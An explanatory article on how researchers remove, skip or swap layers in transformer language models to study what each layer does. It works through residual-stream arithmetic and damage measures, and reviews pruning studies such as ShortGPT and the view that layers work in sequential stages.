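# Removing layers from large language models to understand how they work

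## How a transformer layer works and what removing it does

A large language model is a stack of layers that share the same design, but each layer has its own learned numbers. Text passes through the stack from bottom to top. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 80. To study how the model works, a researcher deletes a layer, skips it, or swaps it with a neighbour, then compares the altered model's predictions with those of the intact model on the same text.

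The idea of removing layers to see what they do comes from biology, where scientists infer what an organ or brain region does from what fails without it. Experiments on language models usually find at first that most layers can be removed one at a time with little visible harm. Some researchers conclude that many layers add little. Others think that layers do different jobs in sequence and that the network tolerates a gap, while a third group thinks the result depends heavily on how the layer is removed. All three views start from the same arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand.

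### Why readable weights are not enough

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine exactly what it computes for any input. Anyone who has the model's files can print the weights, but nobody can tell from reading them what a given part computes or why the model gives one answer rather than another. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute this to how models are made. Developers design a training process and the capabilities emerge from it, so developers don't need to understand the mechanisms and almost never do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers also struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a particular behaviour because models have billions or trillions of weights and spread information over many neurons.

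People also call a model a black box when its owner keeps the weights secret, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) does for closed-weight models. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on what it means for a computation to be opaque, notes that an algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others. Secret weights make a model opaque in this way, to the public but not to the company's engineers. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but would not explain how the model arrives at an answer. Layer removal is meant to help explain that, and it requires the weights, so experimenters work mostly with open models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

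Researchers remove layers rather than other parts of the model mostly because it is convenient. The design marks where each layer begins and ends, and the stack still runs with one missing. Sharkey and colleagues warn that these borders may be the wrong places to divide the network. Some evidence suggests that what a model represents can span several layers, and experiments that alter single layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit to match the network's real working parts.

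### From tokens to a prediction

Before the model runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, or long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. The vector that each layer adds to it is the layer's update.

A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer gathers information from other positions in the text; in a model that predicts the next token, it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. It is the only place where one token can affect the vector of another. The feed-forward sublayer then applies a small neural network to each position separately. In front of each sublayer stands a normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025),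 in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer in four lines, where h is the stream as it arrives:

a = Attention(Norm(h))
h′ = h + a
m = FeedForward(Norm(h′))
new h = h′ + m

The layer's update is a + m, the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. The feed-forward sublayer works on a stream that already contains the attention output. In the Pythia family, however, both sublayers work in parallel on the same input, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) points out. Either way, the layer adds one vector per position.

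After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix called the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Normalisation complicates comparisons between layers, because the stream tends to grow longer as updates are added, and an update of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one. Csordás and colleagues therefore divide each update's length by the length of the stream it joins before comparing early and late layers.

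### One update gone, many inputs changed

With the two sublayers folded together, the layer becomes a single equation:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f stands for everything that layer computes, with its own weights. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, begin from this equation and unroll it. Put the equation for each layer into the equation for the next, and a model whose layers run from 1 to L gives

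h(L+1) = h(1) + f₁(h(1)) + f₂(h(2)) + … + f_L(h(L)).

The final stream is the embedding plus all the updates. (This holds for models that normalise only what enters a sublayer. Some older transformers normalise the stream itself after each addition, so that every step also rescales what came before.)

Bypassing a layer means passing its input on unchanged, so that h(l+1) = h(l) and the layer's update is zero. This removes one of the eighty terms from the sum, but the terms are not independent, because h(3) contains the update of layer 2, h(4) contains those of layers 2 and 3, and so on. Bypassing a layer therefore also changes the input to every layer above it, and each of those layers may then produce a different update.

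A toy model whose stream is a single number shows both effects. The stream starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 1.0 times its input to the stream, layer 2 adds 0.5 times, and layer 3 adds 0.1 times.

| What the experimenter does | Stream, step by step | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 → 2 → 3 → 3.3 | 3.3 | none |
| Bypass layer 1 | 1 → 1 → 1.5 → 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Bypass layer 2 | 1 → 2 → 2 → 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
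| Bypass layer 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Swap layers 2 and 3 | 1 → 2 → 2.2 → 3.3 | 3.3 | none |

In the intact model, layer 2 adds 1.0, but removing it lowers the output by 1.1. The extra 0.1 comes from layer 3, which now receives 2 instead of 3 and so adds 0.2 instead of 0.3. Layer 1 also adds 1.0, but removing it lowers the output by 1.65 because the two layers above it then work on a smaller input. Removing layer 3 lowers the output by only the 0.3 it adds, since no layers are above it. Gromov and colleagues expected this pattern in real models, with a deletion near the bottom doing more harm than one near the top because its effect spreads through more layers.

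Csordás and colleagues measure the knock-on effect by running a prompt once normally and once with a layer skipped, then recording the fraction by which each later layer's update changes. In the toy model, skipping layer 2 changes layer 3's update by a third.

The last row of the table shows that running layer 2 after layer 3 instead of before it leaves the output unchanged, even though removing layer 2 cuts the output by a third. The order makes no difference because each toy layer multiplies the stream by a fixed factor (2, 1.5 and 1.1). Deletion tests whether the output depends on a layer's update, while swapping tests whether it depends on the layer's place in the order.

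The order of real layers can matter because they are not fixed multipliers. Suppose layer 3 adds 0.3 only when its input exceeds 2.5. In the normal order, it receives 3 and the output is still 3.3. After a swap, it receives 2 and adds nothing, so the output is 3.0.

The same loss can also be found by multiplying out 2 × 1.5 × 1.1 as (1 + 1)(1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.1). This gives eight terms, one for each choice of which layers to go through and which to skip. The four terms that involve layer 2 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to the 1.1 lost by bypassing it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this picture for image-recognition networks. A network with n layers contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one layer cuts half of them. The paths add up this way only when every layer is a plain multiplier,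 but the picture explains why a network with skip connections still has a route from input to output when a layer is removed.

### Ablation, pruning, healing and swapping

Researchers ablate a layer by switching it off temporarily during a test to learn what depends on it. Engineers prune layers, which means deleting them permanently, usually to make a model smaller or faster. Removing whole layers suits engineers because it saves time on every run, whereas deleting scattered individual weights makes a model smaller but not necessarily faster.

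Removing a layer involves the same arithmetic whether the goal is to shrink the model or to understand it. But pruning is often followed by healing, a short finetuning that repairs the mismatch between layers that have become neighbours. Gromov and colleagues healed their pruned models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Healing makes sense for an engineer, but it makes it harder to tell what the missing layer did. It changes the model's weights, so if the healed model does well, the remaining layers may never have needed the missing one or may have learned to compensate for it. A figure for "layers removed without loss" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured before or after healing.

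In a swap, both layers still run once, but in exchanged order. Lad and colleagues swap adjacent layers throughout the stack and compare each result with a bypass at the same depth. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, calls the swap "interchange" and distinguishes it from replacement, which copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one computation runs twice and the other not at all. In the toy model, replacing layer 2 with a copy of layer 3 gives 2 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 2.42, whereas swapping the two layers still gives 3.3. Bypass is one of several ways to ablate a layer. Another is to substitute an average value for the layer's update.

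### Measuring the damage

We can measure the damage from bypassing a layer by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. Suppose a model has to continue "I would like a cup of". The intact model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2. With one layer bypassed, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

KL divergence compares the two distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the intact model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the intact and the altered probability. Here that is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Identical distributions give zero, and there is no upper limit. Garcia counts an average below 0.05 as negligible and one of 0.10 or more as a sign that two layers compute meaningfully different things. Individual values can be far above the average, though. For the two most interchangeable layers of GPT-2 Medium, Garcia measured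 a mean of 0.036 over 100 prompts but a worst case of 0.25.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Here both rank "tea" first, so the measure records no damage. It is easy to understand, but it misses any shift in probability that leaves the top-ranked token unchanged. Lad and colleagues report it over a million tokens of text, together with KL divergence, which does detect such shifts.

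Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the actual text, whereas KL divergence and top-1 agreement measure how far its predictions are from the original model's. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss, where the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. If the text continues with "tea", perplexity at this position rises from 1.25 to 1.67 when the model is damaged. If it continues with "coffee", perplexity falls from 5 to 2.5, so the damaged model scores better than the intact one. Such chance effects mostly cancel out over a long text.

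Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A common test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge and problem solving with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Accuracy changes only when the model chooses a different option, so the probabilities it assigns to the options can shift without changing the score. Gromov and colleagues found that question-answering accuracy held steady over a range of layer removals that already raised next-token loss. Whether a layer seems important can therefore depend on which of the four measures a paper reports.

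### Inspecting the stream without removing anything

Removal experiments are often paired with two other tools, which leave the model intact. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property in the model's internal vectors, such as whether a sentence is about the past. The probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies the vector by learned weights and turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If a probe does much better on the output of layer 12 than on that of layer 8, the property has become easier to detect somewhere between them, but this does not show that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and a property can be present in the stream without affecting the output. A removal experiment can show that the output depends on a layer, but not what information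 the layer supplied.

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last normalisation and unembedding to the stream at a middle layer to get a next-token prediction. Repeating this after every layer gives a series of predictions, and their KL divergence from the final one shows at what depth the answer forms. The method assumes that the middle layers encode information in the same form as the last. Where they do not, the lens can produce nonsense even when the stream holds plenty of information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses this with a variant, the tuned lens, that learns a separate correction for each layer.

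### From image networks to language models

Veit and colleagues trained an image classifier of 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks with skip connections, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Performance barely changed, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image, although they had expected the network to break because each deletion changes the input to everything above it. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, removing any single layer reduced performance to chance. When they deleted more blocks from the residual network or shuffled their order, the error rose smoothly. They concluded that the paths through such a network depend little on one another and behave rather like a committee whose members vote. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, soon added that the committee changes during training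 as longer paths gain weight.

Work on transformers began with the engineers' question. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) skipped layers at random during training so that the finished model would still work with layers missing, a technique they called LayerDrop. A 16-layer language model trained this way and then cut to 8 layers reached a perplexity of 20.78, which finetuning improved only to 20.56. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did badly after comparable cuts. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, showed that ordinary finetuning could achieve much of the same effect. They took BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, 12-layer models that users adapt to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, and dropped layers from the top, the bottom, the middle, in alternation,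 or wherever a layer's output most resembled its input. Then they finetuned the remaining layers on each task. Without its top six layers, BERT lost 2.91 points on average and XLNet lost 1.81. Cuts at the bottom did the most harm in every model. Because the finetuning came after the cut, these figures show how well a shortened model can learn a task, but not exactly what the missing layers had contributed. The tuned-lens paper of 2023 applied the test that Veit and colleagues had run, removing one layer at a time without retraining, to transformers, and its authors knew of no earlier attempt. Only the first layer proved crucial, and removing any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

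## The view that many layers add little

The tuned-lens paper removed one layer at a time, so it did not show how many layers a model could lose at once. In 2024 two groups reported that some models could lose a quarter of their layers, and others nearly half, with almost no change in exam scores. Researchers who hold this view conclude that many of the upper layers do very little.

The argument for this view starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum of layer updates. If a layer changes the stream only slightly, the layers above it receive almost the same input whether or not it runs. Deleting it should then do almost no harm, because its indirect effects through later layers are also small. Evidence for this would be that the stream barely changes over many layers and that the model still works without them. The case would be stronger if other layers made no use of what those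 layers add.

### Scoring layers by how far they turn the stream

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rated each layer by comparing the vector that enters it with the vector that leaves it. Their Block Influence score for layer l is

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Men and colleagues average the cosine between a layer's input and output over the token positions in a set of sample texts, then subtract the average from 1 to get the layer's score. They treat a layer with a score near zero as unimportant because it hardly changes the direction of the residual stream.

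The score depends only on direction. Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *ShortGPT*, explain that most models normalise the stream before using it, so its length matters less than its direction. But a sizeable update can still score low. An update a third as long as the stream, and at right angles to it, turns the stream by about 18 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.95 and a score of 0.05. An update that points exactly along the stream scores zero, however long it is.

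The pruning method runs the model on unlabelled text (the paper used PG19, a collection of old books), records the stream before and after every layer, computes the scores and deletes the lowest-scoring layers. It needs no retraining.

Before cutting several layers at once, Men and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-2-7B and from Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese. Removing most of the middle and later layers made little difference, and removing layers with low scores tended to do the least harm. Removing one of the first few layers or the last layer did much more harm. To find out why the last layer mattered, they removed its sublayers in Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65 without the attention sublayer, to 12.35 without the feed-forward sublayer and to 13.37 without both. They suggest that this feed-forward sublayer in effect belongs with the unembedding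 that follows it.

Men and colleagues then deleted 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's introduction, or to 54.69 according to its results table, both far above the score expected from guessing. Over 13 tests, the shortened model kept 92% of the original average. Two rival methods, which shrink layers instead of removing them, kept 63% and 71% at about the same model size. Men and colleagues infer that these models have more redundancy in depth than in width. They also removed a quarter of the layers from two language models that are not transformers. Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average and RWKV-7B kept 73%.

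These percentages overstate how much ability the pruned models retain, because a model that only guesses still earns points. One of the rival methods reduced Baichuan2-7B to 25.18% on MMLU and to 50.33% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Both scores are about what guessing would produce, yet the same table lists this model as retaining 45% of its original average score. A fairer scale would start near 45% instead of at zero.

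Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from Llama-2-7B. The model's score on MMLU, an exam benchmark, rose slightly, from 43.17 to 43.35, but it became much worse at predicting text, with its perplexity increasing from 8.03 to 40.78.

Researchers still build on this kind of score. *Speech Block Influence* (2026) adapts it to models that process speech. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* objects that the cosine mainly captures geometry rather than how much information a vector carries. It instead measures entropy, a standard gauge of uncertainty, and finds that entropy falls in the early layers and then rises through most of the rest, so by that measure the later layers still have a considerable effect.

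### Cutting a block and healing the join

Gromov and colleagues were finishing their paper when *ShortGPT* appeared. They remove a block of consecutive layers instead of picking layers one by one. Each gap in the stack gives the layer above it an input unlike the one it had in training, and removing one block leaves only one gap, however many layers the block contains. Their algorithm works as follows.

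1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. For each possible starting layer l, measure the angular distance between the stream that enters layer l and the stream that enters layer l + n. Average it over many sample texts.
3. Pick the starting layer with the smallest distance.
4. Delete layers l to l + n − 1 and pass the input of layer l straight to layer l + n.
5. If necessary, heal the model.

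The angular distance is

d = (1/π) × arccos( cos(h(l), h(l+n)) )

The arccosine converts the cosine to an angle, and dividing by π gives a distance from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 0.318 radians, so the distance is about 0.10. Gromov and colleagues take the vectors at the last token of each text because only that position can draw on the whole text. They measure across the whole block, which matters because five layers that each turn the stream by 0.10 could move it 0.50 from its original direction, or their turns could cancel out and leave it close to that direction.

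"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2023. To heal the models after removing layers, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits and trained small add-on matrices in the feed-forward sublayers, so that every experiment fitted on one graphics processor. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing.

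| Family | Sizes | Layers | Share removed when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral | 7B | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen | 7B, 14B | 32, 40 | 20% |

With healing, only slightly more layers could be removed before the collapse. The same pattern appeared on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, though healing helped more there. For Llama-2-13B, neither the order nor the number of solved examples in the prompt changed the results much.

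Before healing, next-token loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where the exam scores collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and linearly, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. For Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers had been removed. Gromov and colleagues could not explain why healing removes the sudden change in loss but not in exam scores. The steady rise shows that the removed layers helped predict the next token even where MMLU stayed flat.

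The smallest angular distances were in the deeper layers, as the view predicts. Blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest distances, so Gromov and colleagues advise never deleting it. In the Qwen models, some early blocks also had small distances, and the researchers think this explains why those models collapsed so soon. If they are right, a block with a small angular distance may still be needed.

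They also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, a cruder rule that needs no measurements. This quickly wrecked the model without healing, but worked almost as well as the careful method once the model was healed. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join rather than teaching the model new knowledge. That seems reasonable, since the finetuning used ordinary web text and not exam questions. Still, the damage before healing shows that the deleted layers were doing something the last layer relied on, even if brief finetuning could make up for it.

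Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for how many layers a model can lose. Training may fail to make proper use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may hold most of the knowledge that exams test, while the deeper layers could still do other work. MMLU scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers suspect that the deeper layers help with reasoning, because scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell as soon as they removed any layers.

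### Removing attention and feed-forward sublayers separately

A layer can matter because of only one of its halves, as the last layer of Llama-2-7B did. *FINERCUT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats every attention and feed-forward sublayer as a separate candidate for removal, which gives 160 candidates in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. It also judges a sublayer by its effect on the model's final output rather than by how much it changes the stream. The method tries deleting each remaining candidate in turn, compares the altered next-token probabilities with the original ones, deletes the candidate that changes them least, and starts again. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, worked best for this comparison. Repeating the search after every deletion allows for the possibility that one sublayer may become more important once another is gone, but it makes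 the method slower. It takes 27 minutes for Llama-2-7B, against one minute for the two methods of the previous groups.

Removing a quarter of all sublayers without retraining lowered Llama 3 70B's average score on eight tests only from 75.5% to 74.1%. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 68.0% to 60.1%. Most of the removed sublayers were attention sublayers. In the larger model, Zhang and colleagues could remove 34 of the 80 attention sublayers while keeping 99% of its performance. The cuts in that model removed all attention between about layer 40 and layer 70, leaving more than 20 feed-forward sublayers in a row after a single attention sublayer. Over that stretch, the model processed each token's vector without taking in new information from other tokens.

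To save time, the search covered only the last 60% of the layers until it had removed more than 40% of the sublayers. This rule partly determined how deep in the model the cuts fell. It does not explain why more attention sublayers than feed-forward sublayers were removed, because both kinds were available at every depth searched. That pattern may not hold for every design, though. In Mixtral-8x7B, which has several alternative feed-forward networks in each layer, the cuts were split more evenly between the two kinds, and performance dropped by 17%.

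A group at the University of Maryland reached a similar conclusion about attention. TechTalks' *LLMs don’t need all the attention layers, study shows* (2024) reports that the group removed a substantial portion of the attention sublayers, which made the models smaller and faster without degrading performance.

Newer work suggests that some of the removable attention may go mostly to the marker at the start of the text. An attention sublayer consists of many heads, which gather information separately, and each head must spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens available to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines heads that put most of their attention on the start marker. When single heads were deleted from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, deleting one of this kind left the MMLU score close to normal, while deleting others sometimes lowered it. The removable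 heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. Because only one head was deleted at a time, these results do not show that all such heads could be removed together.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the two earlier methods on the newer Llama models, using their own code and no healing. With a quarter of the layers removed, Llama 3 70B still performed well under both methods, averaging 71.0% and 70.7%. Both methods failed on Llama 3 8B, where the average fell from 68.0% to 40.6%, MMLU fell from 66.2% to 35.7%, and perplexity rose from 11 to around 1,000. When Men and colleagues made a similar cut to Llama-2-7B, it kept almost all of its MMLU score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gromov and colleagues, who regard healing as part of their method. But it shows that the figure of a quarter, which was based on models from 2023, does not necessarily apply to a newer model of about the same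 size.

### What the upper half of the stack contributes

Csordás and colleagues studied what the deeper layers do in an intact model and which other layers depend on them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and checked their findings on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3. Most of the results come from only ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to missing layers and because it should require several steps that build on one another.

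The first measurement was the size of each update relative to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

They also measured the cosine between each update and the stream it joins, whereas Men and colleagues compared the stream before a layer with the stream after it. Csordás and colleagues found that the before-and-after cosine is very high at every depth, often close to 1, because a transformer's vectors point in a narrow range of directions. The cosine of the update itself varies much more. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what the stream already contains, a negative value that it erases some of it, and a value near zero that it adds something new. The values were negative in much of the first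 half of the stack and turned positive around the middle, so the later layers mostly reinforced what was already there. They warn that this reading is rough, since one update can add, strengthen and erase at the same time.

The size of an update does not show whether anything depends on it. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured how skipping each layer in turn changed the updates made by later layers. For each later update, they kept the largest change at any position in any prompt, in case a layer mattered only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second result is more convincing because the effect was weak even for the most affected token. But ten problems may be too few to include the rare cases the maximum was meant to catch.

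The same experiment also gives the main reason not to call these layers useless. When Csordás and colleagues measured effects on the model's output instead of on later layers' updates, the late layers were about as important as the early ones. Skipping a late layer changed the probabilities for the current token, even though it barely changed what other layers did. They conclude that the late layers perform "important, but independent, computations" that refine the prediction.

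A further test measured each layer's effect on later tokens alone, by skipping the layer at a chosen position in the text and all earlier positions, then recording changes only at later positions. The effect fell away from about the middle layer and almost vanished in the second half, apart from a few layers at the very top. Some decline is expected, because a change can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and a layer near the top has few layers above it. But that alone would produce a gradual decline with depth. Also from about the middle, the logit lens's predictions moved quickly towards the model's final answer, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five.

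A later experiment with *ShortGPT* fits this division. Llama-2-13B solved 28.89% of GSM8K problems intact and 2.35% without ten of its layers. Men and colleagues then let the tokens of the question skip those ten layers but sent every token that the model generated through all 40. Accuracy recovered to 26.91% without retraining, so the model needed the ten layers mainly while it wrote the answer. Men and colleagues attribute the original failure to small errors that accumulate as the model generates text. A multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem because the model only has to rate answers it is given.

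The split between the two halves was clearer in some of the models that Csordás and colleagues examined than in others. It also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and training Llama 3.1 70B to follow instructions did not remove it. It was weaker in Qwen 3, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40. Its late layers mattered more than its early ones, so cutting its upper half based on the Llama results would remove the more important layers.

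### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, each step must happen in a higher layer than the step whose result it uses. The model should then use higher layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. For three layers with importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.7. If importance shifts toward the higher layers, to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score rises to 2.3.

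They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts. A question with two links might ask for the capital of the country where a certain person was born. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of links. But they used only 20 examples for each level, so they could have missed a small trend. The score also measures only effects on later positions, so it could miss extra computation for the token the model is about to produce.

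A second method partly fills that gap. It replaces one token's stream at one layer with an average vector that carries no specific information, then checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model had already finished using that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle layer and hardly at all afterwards. Numbers needed for later steps stayed in use no longer than those needed for earlier steps, which suggests that the model was not working through the sum in order. The result was less clear for a question with two linked facts, though the second half of the layers still contributed little. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but again a roughly fixed number whatever the problem.

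These tests provided no evidence that a model uses more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues leave open how it solves those problems instead. A model can also write out intermediate results and read them back, which requires no extra layers, so it can perform well on long problems even if its computation for each token is shallow.

In the last experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested what a deeper model does with its additional layers. They trained a linear map, a single matrix multiplication, from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. If the large model performed new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle layers of the small model best predicted the middle layers of the large one. The researchers conclude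 that the deeper model splits the same computation into smaller steps.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The maps show that the two streams contain related information at corresponding depths, but one would also expect this if the models reached similar predictions in different ways. Training the maps took 80 days of processor time, so the authors tested only this pair, and they say others should check the result on more and deeper models.

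Additional layers do seem to help. Across 132 open models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher even after they accounted for layer width. To reconcile this with their other results, they suggest that extra layers let a model adjust its prediction in finer steps. This would improve the prediction a little each time and explain why further depth brings smaller and smaller gains.

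## The view that layers do different jobs in sequence

Some researchers think layers do different work at different depths. If extra layers only let a model adjust its prediction in finer steps, neighbouring layers should instead do much the same work. On these researchers' account, a model first joins tokens into words and names, then works out what these mean in context, then turns that into candidate next tokens, and near the end discards the poor candidates. They think removing one layer does little harm because other layers share its job.

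Lad and colleagues give the fullest account of this view in a paper released in 2024 and revised in 2025 for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The paper covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Where a model is sensitive

Lad and colleagues bypassed and swapped layers in the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models without finetuning, then tested them on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The altered models made the same top-1 prediction as the intact models 72–95% of the time.

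That range does not hold for the first layer. Bypassing or swapping it ruined the predictions, and the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Swapping the last two layers did the same kind of damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. Bypassing or swapping the layers in between did little damage.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than bypassing one. This counts against the idea that middle layers add almost nothing, because bypassing a useless layer should do no more harm than running it one place out of order. Lad and colleagues take the result as evidence that some layers, like the multipliers in the toy model, give the same result in either order, though they say the idea needs more experiments.

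GPT-2 was more robust to layer removal than Pythia. One likely reason is that it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Another is that GPT-2 XL has 48 layers for its 1.5 billion parameters, while Pythia 1.4B has only 24, so bypassing one layer of Pythia removes about twice as much of the model.

### Four proposed stages

| Stage | Proposed job | Effect of bypassing one layer |
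|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe at the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about each token in its context | Small |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Small |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress poor candidates and settle the probabilities | Larger again towards the end |

Bypassing layers does little damage in either the feature engineering or the prediction ensembling stage, so it gives no reason to separate the two. It shows that models are sensitive to losing early layers, tolerate losing middle ones, and differ in how sensitive they are to losing the last ones. Lad and colleagues used other measurements to divide the middle in two and to say what each stage does.

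*Detokenization.* A tokenizer often splits a rare word or a person's name into several tokens, which the model must recombine. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This fits Pythia especially well because its sublayers run in parallel, so the first feed-forward sublayer receives only the current token. Without the first layer, the later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. Lad and colleagues also reasoned that if early layers join neighbouring tokens, attention in those layers should go mostly to nearby positions. The share of attention going to the previous five tokens was indeed higher in early layers than in later ones. This shows where the layers get their information but not what they do with it, so as evidence of the joining itself, Lad and colleagues rely on earlier studies that found neurons responding to particular sequences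 of tokens.

The evidence for a feature engineering stage includes a probe for word meaning, based on Word-in-Context, a test of whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. In every model, the probe's accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then declined. Over the early layers where accuracy rose, the logit lens showed almost no progress towards the final prediction. Lad and colleagues conclude that these layers prepare information that the model has not yet turned into a prediction. The logit-lens result is weaker evidence than the probe result, because a prediction could already be there in a form the lens cannot read.

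*Prediction ensembling.* From about halfway through the model, the logit lens's predictions begin to approach the final one, and neurons that promote particular tokens become more common. Each neuron in a feed-forward sublayer adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. Lad and colleagues use the term "prediction neuron" for one that mainly raises the scores of a group of related tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", and "suppression neuron" for one that mainly lowers them. They suggest that many prediction neurons contribute to the choice of the next token, so losing one layer removes only a few of the contributions.

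Counting neurons this way favours the upper layers because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron near the bottom can also promote a token by changing what the layers above it do, so the low counts in the first half do not prove that those layers play no part in choosing tokens.

Swapping layers also gives some evidence of a change near the middle. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared what each sublayer adds to the stream before and after a swap. In the feature-engineering region, a feed-forward sublayer that ran one place early produced an output closer to that of the layer it had displaced than to its own usual output, so neighbouring layers there seem able to do each other's work. Past the halfway point, a moved feed-forward sublayer kept producing its usual output, which was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. This suggests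 that these sublayers are more specialised, and it agrees with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that late layers compute fairly independently. The results for attention sublayers were less consistent, as these became more alike in the second half of GPT-2 XL but more distinct in the second half of Pythia.

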